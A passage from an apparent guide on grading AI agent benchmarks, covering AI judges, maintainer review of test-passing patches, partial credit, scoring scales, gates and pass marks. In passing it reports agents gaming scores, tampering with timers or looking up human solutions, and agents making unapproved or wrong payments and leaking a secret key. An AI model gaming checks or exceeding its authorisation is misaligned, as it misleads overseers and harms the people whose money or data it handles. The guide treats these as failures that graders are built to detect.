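| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.849 | 22 | 266 | 56% |

The difference in F1 between the two graders is within the margin of error, but the same agents score ten points lower when graded by GPT-6.1-Sol than by Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections almost cancel, so its average score is about right, and it is the better choice for estimating how much of the work agents get right overall. But it accepts 14% of the unmet criteria, against 3% for GPT-6.1-Sol. For stopping faulty financial models from reaching clients, GPT-6.1-Sol is the better choice, despite its false alarms.

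Each rubric has about a hundred criteria, so even the better judges make about nine wrong verdicts per task. A total score over the whole rubric can still be usable despite these errors, but requiring every criterion to be met would fail many perfect runs.

The study covers only one run per task, and its authors have a stake in Gandalf. However, another team's similar judge, RewardKit, came within 0.012 of Gandalf's F1 on the banking tasks with each of four models, and cost 24–44% less. Letting the judge inspect the work for itself therefore seems to matter more than the choice of product.

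### Expert review

An expert can notice a fault that no rubric mentions, but expert checking needs a skilled person's time. A BankerToolBench task, the kind used in the banking study, takes a banker five hours on average. Checking the result is presumably quicker, but still far too slow for thousands of runs.

Experts also disagree. The bankers differed on about 8% of narrow criteria, and two annotators of web tasks differed on nearly 11% of whole runs. Disagreement can be much larger when reviewers have to decide whether the work as a whole is good enough, as METR found when it asked software developers to do so. Even so, most other graders depend on experts at some point, because somebody has to write and check the answer key or rubric.

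### From passing tests to usable work

Software is the best place to compare automated grading with expert review, since open-source projects already use both. A contributor submits a patch, tests run on it, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the project's code.

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 made a small early comparison of test results with human review. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. Its patches passed the original developers' tests, which it couldn't see, 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR staff reviewed 15 patches, one per task, after excluding runs in which the agent had found the human solution online, and judged none of them good enough to merge as it stood.

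Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. One of the four still had a fault in its main function, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four acceptable, about a third of the time the original work took. The agent had therefore done useful work, but passing the tests did not mean the work was finished.

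Four patches is a very small sample. Even if half of all patches that pass tests were fit to merge, one in 16 samples of four would contain none that were. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and METR used a basic scaffold.

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. It did not tell the maintainers where any patch came from, although they may have recognised some of the old human patches or guessed from the style of the code.

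For the main result, the maintainers reviewed only patches that had passed the tests, and METR counted the others as rejected. This would undercount acceptable patches if the tests had failed many good ones. In a separate check of 31 patches that had failed the tests, METR found a wrongly rejected patch for one of 27 issues. The check was small and METR did not choose the patches at random, so it is weak evidence about how common false fails are.

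The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though every one of them had been good enough for the project at the time. Standards may have changed since then, and some of these decisions are matters of taste. METR didn't want to blame the agents for this strictness, so it adjusted the scores:

1. Take the share of an agent's patches that the maintainers accepted, counting those that failed the tests as rejected.
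2. Divide that share by 0.68, the acceptance rate for human patches. An agent with 34% accepted gets 50%.
3. Divide the agent's pass rate on the tests by the human rate on the same tests. All the human patches passed, so this divides by 1 and changes nothing.
4. Subtract the adjusted acceptance rate from the pass rate.

Averaged over the five models, the automated grader's pass rate was 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate (standard error 2.7) after adjustment for the maintainers' inconsistency, and 34.9 points higher without it. The two gaps imply that about 58% of patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 34% after the adjustment. METR concludes that, even allowing for their inconsistency, maintainers would refuse to merge roughly half of the patches that pass.

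The adjustment is reasonable but rough. It assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and it ignores bad patches that they accept. If they recognised some of the human patches and accepted them for that reason, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large. The 68% also comes from only 47 patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's standard error leaves out. An acceptance rate of 55% would still leave a gap of about 16 points, and one of 81% would make it about 30.

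The gap also appears in all three projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, and it hardly changes under a more lenient criterion for acceptable work. The maintainers refused some patches because they failed to fix the issue or broke other code, and others because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, even though they worked. The maintainers refused many more patches than Yu and colleagues' 5.2% might suggest because Yu and colleagues looked only for incorrect patches.

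The choice of grader can change an agent's time horizon even more than its success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about eight minutes when graded by the maintainers. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the issues don't vary much in length. It also found that maintainer scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but treats this as only suggestive. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was small and far from statistically significant.

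METR's most important caveat is that the agents had one attempt and could not revise their work after feedback, as human contributors usually can. The study therefore doesn't show that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. The review was also artificial because the maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks, and METR told them that the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. Newer models may do better, but a 60% score on such a benchmark doesn't show that an agent can handle 60% of a project's issues unaided.

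### A procedure for choosing and combining checks

1. **Give every part of the success condition its own check.** For the speed-up task, a script outside the agent's reach times the program. A fuzz test compares its output with the original program's, and a comparison of files shows whether anything else changed. A person or an AI judge reads the code to make sure it contains no stored answers. Use the cheapest check that examines the effect itself, and turn to AI judges and experts for whatever is left.

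2. **Feed each check prepared submissions before any agent runs.** Include a right answer in an unusual format, a wrong answer in a perfect format, and an empty file. ComtradeBench's original grader would have failed this test within minutes.

3. **Decide which error does more harm, and combine the checks accordingly.** Suppose that tests fail 5% of good runs and pass 30% of bad ones, while an AI judge fails 15% of good runs and passes 10% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, the combinations work out as follows.

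| Rule | Good runs failed | Bad runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 5% | 30% |
| AI judge alone | 15% | 10% |
| A run must pass both | 19% | 3% |
| A run must pass at least one | 1% | 37% |

This arithmetic assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently, which is a strong assumption. Two judges that use the same model will probably make many of the same mistakes, so adding the second helps less than the arithmetic implies. A test and a judge that examine different evidence are a better pair.

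4. **Spend the expensive check on the verdicts that the cheap one is likely to get wrong.** Strict text matching mostly produces false fails, so Zheng and Hsu accepted its passes and sent only its failures to an AI model, before a person checked the results. Software tests mostly produce false passes, so there it makes sense to review the passes, as METR did. If 400 of 1,000 runs pass the tests, this also saves 600 reviews.

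5. **Keep the grader away from the agent.** Gandalf starts after the agent has finished, and it cannot alter the agent's work. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a study of agents that try to improve machine-learning methods, a separate agent computes each score on data that the working agent never sees. Another agent then reads the transcript for signs that the working agent gamed the score. This matters most when the agent can run code on the machine that grades it.

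6. **Have experts review a random sample of passes and failures.** Hide the automated verdicts and the source of the work, and mix in human work of known quality, because the experts' own strictness is otherwise invisible. The same sample can later serve to estimate the grader's error rates.

7. **Fix the checks and the rule for combining them before comparing agents, and report each check's result separately.** A reader can then see that an agent passed 58% of the tests and satisfied the maintainers 23% of the time, and decide which figure matters for the job at hand.

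## Turning partial success into a number

An agent often passes some checks on a run and fails others. A program it writes can be much faster but wrong on a few inputs, or it can book the right flight but leave out the customer's luggage. Somebody has to decide how much credit such work deserves, and that decision can change which agent looks best.

### All-or-nothing scores and partial credit

An all-or-nothing score is 1 if a run meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. It suits work that nobody can use until it is complete. For example, an agent that finds a flight and enters the passenger's name but doesn't book the seat is of no use to the customer. But if a person will finish the job anyway, a nearly complete result can save hours of work, which a score of 0 doesn't reflect.

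All-or-nothing scores also stop separating agents when the tasks are very hard. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models five times on each of 100 programming tasks that experienced engineers wrote for the benchmark. The four weakest models earned full credit in 1.0% to 3.8% of runs, but with partial credit their average scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had about 19 perfect runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 15, which is too small a difference to mean much, but with partial credit Gemini led by 7.5 points.

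Some of that lead may exist because the researchers discarded and repeated runs that hit a limit on steps or output. This happened 55 times for Gemini and never for DeepSeek. If those 55 runs had counted as zeros, Gemini's average would have been about 36%.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long command-line tasks. Of the 782 runs, 50 reached the pass mark of 0.95, and another 90 fell short but scored at least 0.75. Ten models had no perfect run, so an all-or-nothing score would have ranked them equal.

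Partial credit can hide differences too. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on 108 long jobs in desktop and web software, with about 27 checkpoints per job. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 earned almost the same partial credit, 49.5% and 48.9%, but Opus completed 18.2% of the jobs and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. With 108 jobs, that five-point gap could be partly luck, but anyone who needs finished jobs would still want to see the completion rates.

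### Rescaling a measurement

Before a grader can combine a running time with other results, it has to turn seconds into a score. The usual method gives the starting state 0 and the reference solution 1:

score = (result − start) / (reference − start)

In the speed-up example, the program starts at 120 seconds and the reference solution takes 30. A run of 45 seconds therefore scores (120 − 45)/(120 − 30) = 0.83. If the grader takes logarithms of the times first, the same run scores ln(120/45)/ln(120/30) = 0.71. With a pass mark of 0.8, the run passes on the linear scale and fails on the logarithmic one.

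| Running time in seconds | Linear score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 120 (start) | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 45 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 39 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 30 (reference) | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 1.17 | 1.50 |

The choice of scale also changes the agent's success rate. On the linear scale, a pass mark of 0.8 corresponds to 48 seconds, and seven of the eight runs pass. On the logarithmic scale, it corresponds to 39.6 seconds, and only four of the same runs pass. If the required success rate is 80%, the agent meets it on the linear scale but reaches only 50% on the logarithmic scale.

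A linear scale gives equal credit for every second saved, which suits a company that pays for computing time by the second and will always run the program on a similar amount of data. A logarithmic scale gives equal credit for every halving of the running time, so going from 120 to 60 seconds earns as much as going from 60 to 30. The logarithmic scale is better if the workload is going to grow, because a program that is twice as fast on today's data will often be about twice as fast on next year's. It also gives more credit for late improvements, which tend to be harder to find.

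RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that METR published in 2024, uses logarithms to score some of its tasks. In one, the agent must shorten the running time of a script that trains a language model. The grader takes the logarithm of the running time and rescales it so that the original script scores 0 and the reference solution scores 1.

The logarithmic scale has no upper limit, which can distort averages. A program that finishes in one second scores 3.45 on it, compared with 1.32 on the linear scale, so one run in which the agent tampers with the timer could outweigh several failures. Evaluators can cap scores at 1, but then they can't see when an agent beats the reference solution.

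The choice of scale can even reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent's two runs take 30 and 60 seconds and another agent's runs both take 43. The second agent leads by 0.86 to 0.83 on the linear scale, but the first leads by 0.75 to 0.74 on the logarithmic scale. The task's author should therefore choose the scale before seeing any results and explain the choice.

### Weights, caps and gates

The simplest way to combine several results is a weighted sum:

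S = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Each c is the score on one criterion, from 0 to 1, and the weights w add up to 1. The trouble is that points for minor criteria can make up for the lack of something essential. Vrdoljak and colleagues therefore add two rules. If a run fails a "blocker", an essential criterion, a cap such as 0.60 limits its score. If it fails a gate, it scores nothing:

- score = 0, if the run fails any gate
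- score = min(S, cap), if it passes the gates but fails a blocker
- score = S, otherwise

Suppose the speed-up task weights speed at 0.6, correct output on unseen inputs at 0.3 and notes that explain the change at 0.1. One run takes 45 seconds, gets 90% of the outputs right and has no notes. Its speed score on the linear scale is 0.83, so its weighted sum is 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.77. If fully correct output is a blocker that caps the score at 0.60, the run scores 0.60, and if it is a gate, the run scores 0. A cap is reasonable if a programmer will correct the outputs before anyone uses the program, but a gate is better if the program goes straight into nightly use.

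A task can enter ExpertCrowd-SWE only if its reference solution scores 1 and both the untouched code and a change that only adds a comment score 0. Every weighted criterion must fail on the untouched code, which excludes requirements that are already met at the start, such as leaving the project's own tests alone. These requirements work better as gates, because a gate can only lower the score.

Caps lowered the scores of 7.8% of the 3,495 runs, and gates set another 2.3% to zero. The strongest models lost the most points because their scores were highest before these rules applied. Without the rules, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 3.7 points more than its 67.3%, but the ranking of the seven models would have stayed the same.

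A gate can drastically lower a model's score on a single task. Vrdoljak and colleagues' clearest example of what gates catch is a task about cancelling jobs in a queue. Opus 5.5 scored 0 on it in all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the weakest models overall, averaged 75.6%. A faulty gate would lower the score of good work just as much, so gates need more careful testing than any other check.

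Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, considered gates too harsh for editing PowerPoint slides. In one task, an agent added a missing circle to a diagram but put it in the wrong place and didn't update a related chart. Under the rule of an earlier benchmark, Mind2Web 2, it would have scored 0. They instead subtract a limited penalty:

score = max(0, C − 0.3 × (1 − N))

C is the average score on the essential criteria, and N is the average on the secondary ones, such as tidy formatting and leaving other slides unchanged. A run that meets every essential criterion but fails every secondary one scores 0.7. An agent that does nothing scores 0, even though it leaves every slide unchanged, because here too the secondary criteria can only lower the score.

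To test their rubrics, Gandhi and colleagues had annotators prepare versions of 30 tasks at different stages of completion. The rubric scores largely followed those stages, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the annotators had also helped refine the rubrics, so this was a fairly easy test.

### Justifying the weights

Weights determine how much a gain on one criterion can offset a loss on another. In *ClawTrack*, a benchmark of office and everyday tasks, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give completion a weight of 0.80 and recovery from tool errors a weight of 0.20, so an extra 0.1 in completion counts as much as an extra 0.4 in recovery. They give completion more weight because finishing the task is the main objective. That is a good reason, but it would justify weights of 0.70 and 0.30 just as well.

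Even with equal weights, a score depends on how the task designer divides the job into steps. Suppose a flight-booking task has four equally weighted steps: open the airline's site, enter the date, choose the flight and make the reservation. An agent that completes only the first three scores 0.75, although the customer has no reservation. If the designer merged those three steps into one, the same agent would score 0.5.

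As in the booking example, easy steps can earn credit even though they are worthless on their own. A cap fixes this by limiting the score to, say, 0.1 if no reservation is made. Task designers can also shift weight to criteria that are hard to meet without doing the real work. Li and colleagues weight all parts of a task equally by default but give the final goal more weight where necessary. In many tasks, they also give little weight to file formats and simple examples, and most of the weight to harder cases that the agent cannot see.

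*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), a benchmark of simulated banking work, gives two criteria a combined 50–60% of the weight in every single-assignment task. The agent must reach the right main decision and complete the actions it requires. Scoring both matters because agents reached an acceptable decision in 574 runs but failed to complete the required actions in 173 of them (30%). For example, correctly calculating a customer's refund is of little use until the bank pays it.

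When a person will finish the work, weights based on the time saved are easier to justify. If a job takes a skilled person five hours from scratch, and finishing the agent's version takes one hour, the agent's work scores about 0.8. The four patches that passed the tests in METR's 2025 review would score about 0.67, because fixing them would have taken about a third of the original working time. The finishing time has to include finding out what is missing, which can take longer than fixing it.

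Most benchmarks lack such data, so their weights will partly be guesses. Evaluators can at least recompute the results with other plausible weights. If a different agent then ranks first, the original ranking depended on the guesses, and readers need to know that.

### Harmful actions

An evaluator can deduct points for a harmful action or let it void the whole run. Wu and colleagues void the run by multiplying the rest of the score by a safety score of 0 or 1:

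score = safety × (0.80 × completion + 0.20 × recovery)

They argue that no amount of completed work makes up for an action such as deleting data without permission or leaking private information. Deducting points for such an action would let completed work offset it. If the deduction for deleting a customer's file were 0.2 points, an agent that finished everything but deleted the file would score 0.8, more than a careful agent that finished three-quarters of the work.

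However, a run that fails a gate scores 0 no matter how serious the harm was. In nine of the Bank-World tasks that require the agent to get approval for a specific payment, Rupawalla found 41 runs in which the agent paid without approval or paid the wrong amount, and all 41 scored 0. In one run, Gemini 4 Argon transferred $51,800 when only $43,650 had been approved. In five others, GPT-6.1 Sol paid $20.47 less than the approved amount. A bank may well want to void both kinds of run, since a payment has to match its approval, but it would not treat the two errors as equally serious.

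A gate can also make a capable agent look incapable. An agent that does the whole job but leaks a password gets the same 0 as one that never starts. If the score is meant to measure how much an agent can do, for instance to decide what safeguards it needs, that 0 is badly misleading.

*OSWorld 2.0* reports safety separately and checks some of its tasks for side effects. In one example, an agent successfully uploaded a software project but included a secret key stored in one of the files. For most purposes, the best solution is to void runs with unauthorised or irreversible actions, deduct points for damage that is easy to repair, and also publish the scores with no runs voided, alongside a count of each type of harm.

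### Average scores and full passes

A benchmark that gives partial credit can report the average score, the share of runs with full credit, or both. Let F be the share of runs with full credit and u the average score of the remaining runs. Then

average score = F + (1 − F) × u

Two agents with the same average can therefore differ widely in how often they finish. Bank-World reports both figures. In half of its 50 tasks, the agent works with a simulated bank manager who can supply information, approve actions and change the instructions. Each of four models attempted these 25 tasks eight times. The last column follows from the formula above.

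| Model | Average score | Full passes | Average score of the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.538 | 44.0% | 0.18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.510 | 36.5% | 0.23 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.439 | 42.5% | 0.02 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.426 | 36.5% | 0.10 |

Sol finished tasks more often than Gemini but has a lower average score, because 112 of its 115 unsuccessful runs scored 0. Someone who can complete unfinished work might prefer Gemini, while someone who needs finished work might prefer Sol. With only 25 tasks, though, neither the difference in completion rate nor the difference in average score is statistically reliable.

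Which agent has the highest average score also depends on the judge. The scores in the table come partly from an AI judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the agents tested. When Opus 5.5 graded the same runs, it agreed with Sol on 96.4% of the criteria that needed a judge, but Gemini had the highest average, by 0.571 to 0.566. Opus had the most full passes under both judges. Gates may explain part of this sensitivity, because changing one verdict on a mandatory requirement can move a run from 0 to nearly full credit. The lead was uncertain anyway, since the 95% interval for Opus's average runs from 0.391 to 0.682.

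Confusing the two measures can make progress look much faster than it was. In the original OSWorld 2.0 results from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 20.6%. In September, OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 72.6%. The 20.6% counts only tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint, whereas the 72.6% is an average that includes partial credit, so the gap between them doesn't mean that the success rate more than tripled. With partial credit, Opus 4.8 had already scored 54.8% in the same test.

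Even Opus 4.8's 54.8% and Astra's 72.6% are not directly comparable, because Opus 4.8 attempted all 108 tasks and Astra attempted only those that work without internet access. Astra's tasks also came from an August release that changed some tasks and their grading, according to Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results. OpenAI labels the score correctly in its results table and explains the smaller set in a footnote, but in the main text it says only that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0.

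The gap between the two measures is large because each task has many checkpoints. If an agent had a 97% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, independently of the others, its partial score would be 97% but it would complete only 44% of tasks (0.97²⁷). In practice, failures cluster in certain tasks, so agents fully complete more tasks than they would if checkpoints were independent. With independent checkpoints, an agent with Opus 4.8's partial score would almost never complete a task.

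OpenAI did not publish a full-completion rate for Astra, and nobody can work it out from the partial score. *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a partial score of 72.0% and full completion of 37.8% for its agent before it had practised in the test environment. Those results come from the same August release, using the 82 tasks that work offline. Steel.dev lists another agent, Simular's Sai, with a partial score of 73.0% and full completion of 28.25%, possibly on a different set of tasks. Astra's full-completion rate could plausibly lie between 28.25% and 37.8%, or outside that range.

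*RSIAgent* mixes up the task sets in its main comparison, listing Opus 4.8's scores of 54.8% and 20.6% under the heading of the 82 offline tasks, although both come from the June test with 108 tasks. Public trackers add to the confusion by featuring different measures. The research organisation Epoch AI charts full completion, whereas Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score.

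## Setting the pass mark on a task

A partial score shows how far an agent got, but the person receiving the result usually has to accept or reject it. The pass mark determines which scores they accept. The table applies five possible marks to the speed-up example, where the program initially takes 120 seconds to run.

| Pass mark | Time in seconds | Agent runs that pass (of 8) | People who pass (of 5) |
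|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| Second-fastest person | 33 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean human score | 37.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Three times faster than the start | 40 | 5 | 3 |
| Slowest person | 50 | 7 | 5 |

The mean human score is 0.84 on the logarithmic scale, or about 37.5 seconds. Every row covers the same eight programs, but the agent's success rate ranges from 0% to 87.5%.

Three of the five people miss the mark that comes from their own mean. This is unsurprising, because a mean lies somewhere in the middle of the results behind it. The agent's success rate of 37.5% at that mark is close to the people's 40%, though it would look poor on its own. Evaluators who base a mark on human performance should therefore publish the human success rate next to the agent's.

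### The user's needs

If somebody is going to use the result, the evaluator can base the pass mark on what that use requires. Suppose a company has ten hours each night to run the program 900 times, one run after another, on one machine. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, so the pass mark is 40 seconds per run. Anyone can check this reasoning, and a pass means that the company can use the program.

Needs are harder to express when the work has no natural unit. One solution is to define each score by what the user would do next. Kwa and colleagues did this when maintainers graded solutions to issues in METR's own code:

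- 0: the solution is wrong and needs a fundamental rewrite
- 0.25: it needs small changes before the maintainer can merge it
- 0.75: it has trivial faults, but the maintainer can merge it anyway
- 1: the maintainer can merge it as it stands

A pass mark of 0.75 has a clear meaning on this scale but not on a weighted sum of criteria.

Users' needs differ. A company with half as many runs to do could accept 80 seconds, and all eight of the agent's programs are faster than that. One with 2,000 runs would need 18 seconds, which neither the agent nor any of the people came close to. An 18-second mark would fail every attempt, which is right for that company but useless for comparing agents. A public benchmark can't base its mark on one user, but it can publish the running times so readers can apply their own marks.

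### The reference solution

Most tasks already have a reference solution, which proves that somebody reached the score. But that score depends on one author's skill and effort. If the author had settled for a 45-second solution, seven of the agent's eight runs would pass instead of none.

The mark also needs slack because running times vary. If it equals the reference solution's median time, the reference solution will miss it in about half of its runs. Raising the mark by 5%, to 31.5 seconds, would prevent most of these failures on a quiet machine and would also let the agent's best run pass. Li and colleagues build in slack by requiring each reference solution to score 1 but letting agents pass with 0.95.

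### Human performance

Kwa and colleagues say that they choose marks to represent human performance, but they do this differently for their two sources of long tasks.

The first is HCAST, from which METR drew 97 software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Many of these tasks are scored only 0 or 1. For the rest, METR sets a target score by hand. It tells its baseliners, the skilled people who attempt the tasks for comparison, to reach this score, and agents must reach the same score to pass.

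The second is RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research tasks. METR gave people eight hours and told them to score as high as they could. The pass mark is the mean score of those who worked for seven to nine hours.

HCAST measures how long people take to reach a target score, which METR sets by its own judgement. RE-Bench gives people a fixed amount of time and calculates its pass mark from the scores they achieve. METR kept 286 successful HCAST attempts out of about 460. On the longer tasks the success rate was often below 50%, so an agent that passes one has often done what most of the skilled people who tried it did not.

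The time horizon depends on the pass marks in both HCAST and RE-Bench. An HCAST target that is too high makes agents fail more often, but it also makes people take longer, so the errors partly cancel. In RE-Bench, the human time is always eight hours, so a mark that is too high only lowers the agent's success rate.

A pass mark based on human performance also depends on whose performance is used. When Kwa and colleagues gave issues in METR's code to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. On one issue, a maintainer produced a perfect solution in 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes and scored 0.25. A pass mark based on that contractor's score would accept work that the maintainer would reject.

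Small samples also make the pass mark uncertain. In the speed-up example, the 95% confidence interval for the mean human score corresponds to times from about 28 to 49 seconds. None of the agent's runs passes if the mark is at the 28-second end, and seven pass if it is at the 49-second end. Recruiting more people would narrow the interval, but skilled people's time is expensive. Kwa and colleagues used over 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR (2026) has since expanded the suite to 228 tasks, but only five of the 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours have measured human times. The others rely on estimates.

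### How pay and AI tools shift a human mark

METR paid its HCAST baseliners bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other people. The bonuses did not shift the pass marks, because METR sets those without reference to the baseliners' scores. But they gave people a reason to guess, or to give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. METR also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, as if they were agents, and got about 1.5 hours, although it had paid them for up to eight hours per task. METR considers the 1.5-hour figure artificially low, largely because of the payment scheme.

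Pay matters more when evaluators calculate the mark from people's scores. People who are paid more for finishing quickly may stop at the first decent version, which lowers the mark. AI tools can raise it by helping people score higher than they could alone. METR allowed its RE-Bench baseliners to use such tools and warns that their scores may be too high as a result. In HCAST, it excluded attempts that used forbidden AI tools and reviewed screen recordings to catch cheating.

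Shifts like these can change how many of the agent's runs pass. Suppose that paying the five people to finish quickly leads each of them to hand in a program that takes 20% longer to run. The pass mark based on their mean score rises from 37.5 to 44.9 seconds, and six of the agent's runs pass. If AI tools instead help each person cut the running time by 20%, the mark drops to just under 30 seconds and no run passes.

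Whether the people whose results set the pass mark should have AI tools depends on the claim being tested. To test whether an agent matches unaided human skill, evaluators have to forbid AI tools. A company that wants to know whether an agent would do better than its current staff should allow whatever tools the staff use, even though this raises the pass mark.

### Rank among human competitors

Past competitions provide human results without the need to recruit people for the task. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives agents 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine-learning models. The grader scores the agent's predictions, finds where that score would have placed on the competition's leaderboard, and applies Kaggle's rules for medals. Bronze goes to the top 40% in competitions with fewer than 250 teams, but only to the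 top 10% in those with 1,000 or more. The main result is the share of competitions in which the agent earns any medal.

Ranks make it possible to compare results on tasks scored in different units. One competition may measure errors in dollars and another the share of images labeled correctly, but a place in the top 10% is meaningful in both. A pass mark based on hundreds of teams is also much less sensitive to one person's unusually good or bad performance than a mark based on five.

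However, the mark depends on who entered. If many beginners take part, the same score earns a higher rank. The medal rules also distort the mark, since finishing 60th of 200 teams earns bronze but finishing 600th of 2,000 earns nothing. Scores near the top of a leaderboard are often so close that the difference between a medal and no medal has no practical importance. An agent that enters an old competition also has advantages the original teams lacked, such as newer methods and perhaps training data that contained the winning solutions.

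### Expert judgement

Educational testers have worked for decades on how to set pass marks, such as the score a trainee nurse needs to qualify. Two of their standard methods can be adapted for agents.

The Angoff method, which takes its name from the American psychometrician William Angoff, starts from the criteria:

1. Recruit a panel of people who know the work well.
2. Have them agree on a description of a borderline worker, someone whose work is only just acceptable.
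3. Ask each panellist to estimate, for every criterion, the probability that the borderline worker would meet it.
4. Add up each panellist's probabilities. The total is the score that the panellist expects from the borderline worker.
5. Average the totals. The result is the pass mark.

Panel members often then discuss how their estimates differ, look at some real results and estimate again. Here is an invented example with a panel of two for the speed-up task.

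| Criterion | Panellist A | Panellist B |
|---|---|---|
| Running time at least halved | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Running time of 40 seconds or less | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Code is easy to read | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Notes explain the change | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Total | 3.20 | 2.80 |

The average is 3, so a run has to meet three of the four criteria to pass. Correct output is not one of the four because it should be required of every passing run, whatever its score on the other criteria.

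With this method, experts must say what acceptable work looks like, one criterion at a time. Its weakness is step 3, because people find it hard to estimate probabilities for an imaginary person. The choice of panel also matters. When Kwa and colleagues had several people grade the same solutions, the maintainers' scores correlated at 88–91% with one another, while the contractors' correlated at only 50–60%.

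The contrasting-groups method starts from finished work instead:

1. Collect work that covers a wide range of quality.
2. Ask experts who cannot see the scores to sort it into acceptable and unacceptable work.
3. Compare the scores of the two groups.
4. Put the mark where the fewest pieces of work end up on the wrong side, giving extra weight to the more harmful error.

Suppose experts review the 13 programs from the five people and the eight agent runs. They accept those that take 28, 31, 33, 35, 36, 38, 39 and 41 seconds. They reject those that take 42, 45, 50 and 60 seconds, along with the 40-second program, which is too hard to maintain. A mark of 39 seconds wrongly fails the 41-second program, and a mark of 41 seconds wrongly passes the 40-second one. If a false pass does more harm than a false fail, the mark should be 39 seconds, which four of the eight agent runs meet.

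Experts usually find it easier to judge real work than to imagine a borderline worker. But the method needs plenty of work close to the borderline, which can be hard to find for a new task. It also assumes that the score measures roughly what the experts care about. Running time doesn't measure how easy a program is to maintain, so no pass mark based on it can reproduce the experts' verdict on the 40-second program.

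### Round numbers

Many benchmarks use a round number as the pass mark. Wu and colleagues pass a run if its task score is at least 0.75 and its score for the quality of the agent's process is at least 0.60. Round numbers are easy to remember, and if evaluators fix one in advance, nobody can accuse them of choosing the mark that favours their preferred agent.

Nothing connects a number like 0.60 to acceptable work. On the tasks without images or video, 17 of the 20 models had average process scores between 0.56 and 0.67, so a small change in the mark could reverse many verdicts. Wu and colleagues used a stricter process mark of 0.65 to select runs for training other models, because they wanted to favour high-quality reasoning. That was sensible, since a run can be good enough to pass without being a good example to learn from.

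A percentage can also be the wrong kind of pass mark. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, describe criteria that an agent met if it passed at least 90% of the cases. With 13 circuit designs, 12 correct designs earned full marks, so an agent could pass even when a formal proof had shown that one of its circuits was wrong. The researchers conclude that percentages suit numerical approximations but not criteria where a single failure proves an error.

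### Checking that agents can reach the mark

Before using a mark, the task's author should run the grader several times to confirm that the reference solution passes and the starting state fails. These tests catch many broken graders, but they don't show that an agent can reach the mark while following the instructions. Suppose the instructions for the speed-up task forbid changing the programming language, but the author wrote the 30-second reference solution in a faster language. The reference solution passes every time, even though the best program within the rules might take 36 seconds.

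Liu and colleagues ran into this problem while building ReviveBench, which has 23 tasks. In ten, agents repair scientific software that no longer runs, for example because it depends on outdated packages. In the other 13, they write engineering or business software from a specification, such as a circuit simulator or an accounting system. Graders that the agents can't see compare the results with the original software, established tools or reference programs.

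The researchers recorded 28 defects in these graders. Of these, 24 made the graders reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. In 27 of the 28 cases, the researchers had at first blamed the model. The audit's counts are not error rates, and the imbalance may partly reflect where the researchers looked, because an unexpected failure is more likely than a pass to prompt an investigation.

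Some of the false fails came from marks that agents could not reach by the prescribed route. To find them, the researchers introduced an "achievability probe":

1. Solve every test case by the method that the instructions prescribe.
2. Record how far the result is from the reference answer.
3. Check whether that error is within the tolerance that the grader allows.

The first time they did this, they found that the prescribed methods missed four of the tolerances. They also deleted one case because they could not show that its mark was reachable. In the speed-up example, the author would run the probe by optimising the program in its original language. If the program then takes 36 seconds, the author has to relax the mark or change the instructions.

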